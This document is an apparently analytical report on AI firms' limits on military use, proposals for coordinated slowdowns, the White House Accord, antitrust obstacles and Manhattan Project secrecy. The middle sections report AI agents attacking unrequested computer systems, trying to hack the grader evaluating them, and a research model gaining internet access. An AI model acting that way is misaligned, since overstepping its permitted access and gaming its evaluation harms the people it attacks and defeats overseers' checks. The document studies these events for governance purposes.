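In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported in *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against such a deal. Management had given way in 2018, when staff objected to a single project, but did not this time. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could have had frontier models without Google.

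Google still refuses some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* also quotes a spokesperson saying that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google can more easily decline to build a weapon than control what a customer does with a general-purpose model.

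### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It accepted most military uses, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but wanted its contract to exclude two uses.

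Amodei (2026) explained both exceptions on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The first was mass domestic surveillance. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he warned that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical for defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them.

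The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and label the company a "supply chain risk". Amodei wrote that the government had never applied this label to an American company before. He refused to drop the two exceptions, and the government announced the designation the next day.

#### How rivals responded

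OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed the same two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The company said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

The contract's wording is weaker than the stated limits. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted its exception to apply even where the law allowed such weapons. The original surveillance clause also relied largely on existing law.

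On March 2, OpenAI added a clause to its contract barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Amodei had described the legal gap around such purchases four days earlier. So at least part of what Anthropic had asked for ended up in a rival's contract, perhaps because the dispute had drawn attention to the issue.

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were because its models run only in the cloud, under safety software it controls and with its own security-cleared staff involved. It says that running only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the weapon itself. It also says that the contract refers to current laws and policies, so later changes to them could not loosen the limits. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof, and Transformer's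 *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that its assurance about mass surveillance appeared misleading at best. Limits that depend on how the models are deployed are more than a promise, but outsiders cannot check them on a classified network.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements to use technology from eight companies on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. DW reported that the terms allowed "lawful operational use". *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, objected that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in its contracts. Some of these firms may have negotiated limits that the public has not seen.

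#### What the refusal changed

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by September 10 it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. This was the second time that work on Maven had passed from a firm with limits to firms that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

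Michael said users liked the replacements, though as a party to the dispute he had reason to say so. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and would now use several. If it does, the next firm to refuse a military use will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down the designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation the Pentagon had made under a second law. The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply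 chain risk*).

The September ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its systems and from defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

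The designation harmed Anthropic less than it might have. The company had feared for its wider business, but Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the label covered only Claude's use in Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. By September, Karpf was describing Anthropic as the firm winning the AI race. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts could not have refused so safely. If the designation survives, other firms will also have to weigh the risk of punishment when deciding whether to refuse.

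Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons did not keep frontier AI out of the military. It is unclear whether the refusal prevented either use, because there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used rivals' models for either purpose. The dispute made both limits a public issue, and OpenAI strengthened its contract on one of them.

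### A follower's restraint

Firms other than the leaders also set limits. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make it less useful to criminals. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the new model kept about five sixths of the improvement over it.

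Removing data suits a developer that releases its models' weights, because users can run the model without the developer's filters and may be able to train it to stop refusing requests. Restoring the missing knowledge takes more work, although a skilled attacker could still train the model on cyberattack material. At 81 per cent, the model is still a capable hacking tool.

Moonshot gave up some capability, but its model was still the best open-weight one available in early December. Few paying customers are likely to choose a model for the skills it lost, though security firms that test their clients' defences might. A follower can therefore accept a limit without losing its competitive position. However, this is not evidence that Moonshot was copying an American firm, and it is too early to tell whether other developers of open-weight models will copy Moonshot.

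### Which limits spread

The limits that spread were easy for firms to keep, and few customers objected to them. Publishing a safety framework takes a large firm little effort, and filters against biological weapons block requests that most users never make. Even modest pressure from recruits, the public or governments could be enough to make firms adopt such limits. Laws then made the frameworks harder to abandon.

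Rivals undercut a firm's limits when a powerful customer wanted the restricted use and could buy it elsewhere. Both conditions held for Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and for Anthropic's two exceptions. Staff and public opinion still favored limits, which may be why OpenAI publicly claimed the same ones as Anthropic while accepting a contract with looser wording. Firms were more willing to copy a limit in public statements than in contract terms that would lose them the sale.

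The promise to pause failed for a different reason. The faster its rivals advanced, the more ground Anthropic would have lost by stopping training, even if no rival took a contract from it. The burden of running a filter, by contrast, is about the same however fast other firms move. The test results that were meant to trigger a pause were also too ambiguous to persuade other firms to stop.

This pattern makes a race to the top a poor way to slow AI development, though such a race can spread safeguards that firms can add while continuing to compete. The first firm to slow down falls further behind the faster its rivals move, and recruits and customers would have to value its caution very highly to make up for that. Firms that want a slower pace therefore have reason to seek commitments from their rivals before they slow down themselves.

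## Agreements among leading firms to slow down

If leading firms slow down together, none of them falls behind its closest rivals. They first have to agree on a limit they can measure, a way to check that everyone keeps to it, and a response to any firm that breaks it. They also need a way to deal with developers that never joined. Events in the autumn of 2026 tested how much of this the leading American firms could put in place.

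### What a joint slowdown needs

If a firm promises only to develop AI carefully, nobody can tell whether it has kept its word. An agreement could instead cap the computing power that each firm spends on research. Chips are easy to count, but the cap would restrain firms less as they learned to do more with each chip. A waiting period between training a model and using it for further research would also be easy to check, though a firm might argue that a new model was too small an advance to count. A ban on training models beyond a certain level of capability without matching safeguards would address the danger most directly. However, it would depend on tests, and ambiguous test results were one reason Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

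In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the other developers, which pause too. They resume once adequate safety measures are in place. Reporting a danger therefore doesn't put a firm behind its competitors. The firm still loses time, though, which gives a developer that grades its own models a reason to pass them, so someone else has to run or check the tests.

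These checks have to cover unreleased models, since Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress can undo a slowdown that openness would sustain.

Checks deter cheating only if getting caught is expensive. Suppose breaking the limit is worth G to a firm, inspectors discover a breach with probability q, and discovery costs the firm F. The firm does better by keeping to the limit only if

qF > G.

If a firm would gain $1 billion by breaking the agreement and inspectors catch nine in ten breaches, being caught must cost the firm more than about $1.1 billion to deter it. If inspectors catch only three in ten, it must cost more than about $3.3 billion. If the firm loses nothing when caught, better inspection makes no difference. The loss could come from a fine, from rivals starting to race again, from customers leaving or from a government blocking the model. Rivals and customers can respond only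 if someone tells them about the breach.

Even a well-enforced agreement can slow frontier AI development only until developers outside the agreement catch up, which would take three to ten months according to the earlier estimates.

### Amodei's three-step plan

Two developments persuaded Amodei to publish his plan on September 12, 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that was evaluating them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire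 internet.

Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that current models could teach them a great deal. An extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could, he argued, greatly reduce the risk. His plan would let firms continue training models but make them take enough time to align and safeguard each one. It had three steps:

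1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Coordination among democracies: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

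ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this first step without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators do not slow a firm down, but without them rivals would have little reason to believe a later promise to slow down. Limits on development speed come in the second step, which Anthropic cannot take alone.

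### Endorsements and OpenAI's pauses

The other leading firms quickly endorsed the plan. Berkowitz reported that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed that the firms needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Parekh reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

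Such statements could help in a stag hunt by making each firm more confident that its rivals will slow down, but they change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. None of the endorsements specified a speed or a date, so it would be hard to show later that a firm had broken its commitment.

OpenAI did stop some of its work that summer and autumn. On August 18, before Amodei's essay, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another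 before release.

OpenAI paused in September in response to a security failure and resumed work without waiting for its rivals to act, so the pause is weak evidence that the company would join a slowdown lasting months. It does show that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training for 11 days and remain competitive, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI's halt system could also help carry out a joint pause if outsiders could confirm that the company had used it.

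### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, named the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

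- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

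These layers could catch a dangerous model that the company's own engineers had missed or ignored. On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It would be harder to hide safety problems from a board committee that heard directly from an outside auditor.

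The accord, however, lacks almost everything a slowdown agreement would need. It sets no limit on speed, so a company could follow every clause while racing. Gan found that it leaves the incentive to speed up intact. It has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The auditors report to each company's own board, so a rival might never learn what they found.

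The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If the government shares that view, the accord could make a binding speed limit seem unnecessary and therefore less likely.

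### Evaluators and proposed laws

Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. He had compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the condition above, evaluators raise q, the chance of discovery, but not F, the loss from being caught. A critical report might still drive recruits and customers away from Anthropic, but a firm with less of a reputation for safety would have less to lose.

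Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, goes some way towards meeting this objection. He proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles, which Parekh summarises as follows:

- Companies assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
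- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The White House Accord lacks the power to block a model. Blocking the next model of a firm that broke the rules could deprive it of that model's revenue, which might cost it more than any fine. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the federal law to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agreed on both points but thought liability alone could not ensure safety, because a developer's incentives would still not match the public's.

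### How much a waiting period slows research

Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Parekh notes that the law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The effect depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose a firm trains a new model every T days, and research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one. If the firm has to keep using the old model for w days, it loses

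(w/T) × (1 − 1/k)

of the research it would otherwise have done. The table gives the loss for a firm that trains a new model every 90 days.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5% | 22% | 33% |
| 2 times as fast | 8% | 33% | 50% |

A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a large effect if each model greatly speeds up work on the next. That suits Amodei's purpose, which is to prevent runaway self-improvement. Anthropic's 14 days would set it back very little in most of these cases. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer.

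A firm could avoid the wait by making many improvements too small to count as significant advances. A shared measure of capability would make this harder. Parekh notes that Amodei credited OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Two firms could use it to compare their models, though it might not reflect skills that a model gains later in training.

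### Anthropic's delay and the pace of the field

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will use the time to protect the models' weights from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he was prepared to delay further if he was "not satisfied" with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

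Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But a delay in pretraining does not stop a firm from improving the models it already has.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now following, including several senior leaders. If the staff who moved made up a tenth of the effective talent in capability research, their move would slow that research by about 5 per cent, based on the production function used earlier. Unlike a six-week delay, this slowdown would continue for as long as they stayed in their new jobs. The company has paused the general release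 of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse, which has delayed some launches.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay, Parekh reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time. One day's trading cannot show why the price rose, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected the delay to cost the company much.

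By early December, there was little sign that the field as a whole had slowed. Anthropic itself introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, about a week before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. OpenAI's researchers also used far more agent work in October than in mid-August. These firms might have moved even faster without the events of September, but nothing in their published results shows it.

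Anthropic's delay may matter more for its effect on what rivals do next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is slightly ahead loses little by slowing down and can start racing again if its rivals don't slow down too. Anthropic described its steps as experiments, which leaves it free to start racing again. By early December it was too soon to tell whether any rival would delay a model in return.

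### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Firms that agree to slow down may break the law by doing so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

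Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust violation. Customers would have to make do with older AI models, much as car buyers would pay more if car makers agreed to build fewer cars. Good intentions might not protect the firms even under the rule of reason, because a lower risk of catastrophe is not obviously a benefit to competition.

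A firm that slows down on its own has made no agreement. Felstead uses OpenAI's charter to illustrate the difference. The charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could probably stop competing without legal trouble, since it would be acting alone. But it would need the other developer's consent to assist the project, and a court might see that arrangement as a deal to limit output.

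On September 18, six days after the endorsements of Amodei's plan, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the firms coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming people who pay for it. The subscribers argue that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The firms can answer that each leader gave his own opinion and that nobody agreed to a particular limit. The endorsements were weak commitments because they were vague, but that vagueness could help the firms in court.

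Even a lawsuit that fails can discourage cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests this may be because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators. A pause agreement would depend on those unreleased models.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reported. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. OpenAI can give evaluators access without its rivals' agreement, but it would need that agreement for a joint limit on the speed of development.

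Two of the four ways Felstead proposes to reduce the legal risk involve changing the law. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he proposes allowing restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, as long as the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts the sharing of information about cyber threats.

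Two other options would not require Congress to act. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Firms could also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance. An exemption for sharing information would help firms check on one another but would not clearly let them agree to pause. The change to the research act would address the pause directly.

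*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the firms' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that limited every frontier developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since each firm would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

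### Whether a slowdown protects the leading firms

Critics suspect that the firms want a slowdown because it would be good for business. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would prove that their proposal was "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for limits.

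The leading firms could profit from an agreement to slow down. If new models arrive less often, existing ones earn money for longer before a better product replaces them. Firms that meet to discuss safety might also find it easier to coordinate on prices. Compliance also takes a larger share of revenue at small companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a firm earning $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one earning $200 million.

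A slowdown by the leading firms gives followers time to catch up. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company that builds products on existing models would not have to pay for audits. The burden would fall on a company trying to reach the frontier for the first time. Lawmakers could reduce it by paying for the evaluators, or by charging firms in proportion to their research spending.

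Anthropic's delay and staff transfers partly meet Sacks's challenge. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic accepted a six-week delay before any law required one, although it first completed a share sale worth $81 billion. A 14-day wait is also much easier to accept than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. His case would be stronger if Anthropic adopted the longer wait itself.

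A limit's effect on safety also does not depend on a firm's motives. Lawmakers can write a rule that slows research on more capable models without allowing firms to discuss prices or divide up customers. If the firms asked for permission to do those things too, the critics would have much better evidence that safety was an excuse.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

Amodei accepts that American firms cannot slow down indefinitely if Chinese developers carry on. He wrote in September that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

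A waiting period might erode the American lead only slowly. Suppose a 60-day wait cut American progress by 22 per cent, as in the middle row of the table, while Chinese developers moved as fast as American firms would have without it. A six-month lead would then last about 27 months, or 18 months if each new model doubled research speed. The lead would probably last longer than these figures suggest, since Chinese firms have less computing power and learn partly from American models.

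Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips to preserve the lead. Parekh writes that he and Huang have taken opposite sides on China and open-source AI throughout 2026. Both have a financial interest in the outcome, because without the controls Nvidia could sell more chips and Anthropic would face stronger competition. Tighter controls could make Beijing less willing to accept limits of its own.

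The only known US-China step that bears on a joint slowdown is modest. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China's AI industry was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment".

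Amodei described several possible agreements, which ABC News summarised in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Neither country would give up much, because such weapons could harm both. An agreement to require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

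Governments would find a limit on the pace of AI research harder to verify than a cap on missiles. Satellite images can help estimate a data centre's size, but they cannot show whether its chips are serving customers, testing safeguards or training a more capable model. Inspectors would have to see inside, where they might also learn commercial or military secrets. A limit on total computing capacity would be easier to verify, but it would restrict ordinary uses of AI as well as dangerous research.

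The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that democracies alone cannot govern risks on this scale. It proposes a UN process on verifying frontier AI and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. These would give a say to countries that face the risks but have no frontier developers. They would do less to slow the race, which depends mainly on firms in the United States and China, and negotiating them could take longer than the leaders' advantage lasts.

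Some developers outside the accord are American, including Amazon, which released the weights of its Ergo model in December. A federal law could require Amazon to test such a model before release, but it could not make Moonshot do the same in China. American regulators could stop a US company from offering Moonshot's Kimi to its customers, but they could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. An agreement among the leading American firms could therefore delay the most capable systems, but it would do much less about dangerous abilities that open-weight models already have.

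## What the Manhattan Project shows about racing and restraint

In 1939, a few physicists sought a voluntary agreement to keep dangerous results from Nazi Germany, but one leading laboratory refused to join. Three years later, the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It did so largely because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first, though Germany was nowhere near doing so.

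### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which could run a power station or cause an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone had discovered fission. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) records that leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable.

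On February 2, 1939, soon after news of fission reached America, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group in the field, that they might have to withhold results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. So Joliot had good reason to think that if he waited, Fermi would publish first. In mid-March, Joliot's group reported that fission releases neutrons.

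Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision, and Columbia asked the journal to hold their papers. On March 31, Szilard's allies cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to record who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

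Joliot refused. He believed in open science and could hardly imagine everyone keeping to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or the Danish physicist Niels Bohr might have carried more weight. The French group could also have lost its funding for work on nuclear power if it came second, and a mistaken American press report had convinced the group that the secret was already out. The possibility of a bomb, however, was common knowledge in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of press coverage at the time.

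Joliot was like a stag hunt player who thinks others will probably defect and expects to lose a lot by holding back alone. Szilard thought he could change those payoffs. He argued that if the Americans withheld their results while Joliot kept publishing, Joliot would be at a disadvantage, because they could read his papers and he could not read theirs. Szilard's colleagues at Columbia were not convinced and published.

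On April 22, the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart credits it with prompting scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to approach their governments.

### Self-censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in neutral America kept publishing, though Szilard held back a paper on reactor design. In June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed work by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on the first step in making plutonium. Plutonium can fuel a bomb and is much easier to separate than the rare form of uranium that can also fuel one.

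The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest privately. Breit expected to publish these later with their original dates, so that authors would keep the credit. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

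Szilard had asked each laboratory to trust the others, whereas Breit needed only a few journal editors to cooperate. By June 1940 German troops were also overrunning France, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to the journals may be the few firms that supply advanced chips, though unlike journal editors, these firms lose revenue when they refuse a customer.

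Breit's committee came too late to stop McMillan and Abelson's paper. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) reports that German physicists had read it by July or August 1940 but never worked on plutonium. Szilard's fears about what such a clue would reveal were reasonable, but the clue could help Germany only if its physicists acted on it.

### Whether secrecy about graphite misled Germany

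A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940, Fermi found that graphite absorbed few neutrons. At Szilard's urging, a senior colleague asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and he did. In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in graphite, and the German programme settled on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

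Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reanalysed the wartime measurements in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and reached a different conclusion. By their corrected figures, Bothe's graphite absorbed almost twice as many neutrons as the graphite made for the first American reactor, because it contained much more boron. A German physicist detected the boron in 1941. The German army also knew about it by February 1942, but concluded in a review that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

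The Americans had better raw material for graphite. They found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, then used the government's highest wartime priority to take over production at the largest graphite maker. Germany was so short of coke that it could not make enough steel.

The Germans would also have learned little from Fermi's figure if it had been published. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had already predicted the same value in 1939. Fermi's measurement was too low, almost certainly because of an error in his method. Publication might have made the Germans suspect Bothe's sample sooner, but it would not have helped them get purer coke.

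Popp and de Klerk argued in 2023 that the German decision was not scientifically compelling. They cited a 1947 exchange in which Siemens, which made the graphite, told Heisenberg it could have produced a purer grade. Park and colleagues answer that Siemens probably meant heating the graphite to a higher temperature, which removes many impurities but not boron. Popp and de Klerk changed their position in 2026. With Bruce Cameron Reed, they accepted in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Bothe had measured correctly and that heavy water was the right choice for Germany.

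Keeping the graphite figure secret therefore probably made little difference. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) cautions more generally that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because German officials may have had information about the Allied project that they did not believe or did not pass on.

### Racing against a bomb that Germany was not building

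American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, as the United States was deciding to build bombs on an industrial scale. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943." Compton had no intelligence on German progress, but he assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones and had started earlier. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, considers the fear genuine but notes that it also helped Compton argue for faster work on his own project.

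Germany made the opposite decision in 1942. In February its army concluded that uranium research would not help win the war and handed it to civilian officials. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, decided that no bomb would be ready in time. The whole German effort employed fewer than 100 people and cost about $2 million, about a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost.

Historians disagree about why Germany did not build an atomic bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* describes the historian Mark Walker's influential view that German scientists and officials thought nobody could build a bomb before the war ended. Popp and colleagues argue that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, so Germany had no bomb programme that could fail. On either account, the Manhattan Project had no serious German competitor from 1942 onward.

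The Allies took about three years to become sure of this.

| Date | What Allied officials concluded |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton fears German bombs in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence finds no serious German bomb effort |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, refuses to treat the British finding as final |
| June 1944 | War Secretary Henry Stimson describes the race to congressmen in the past tense |
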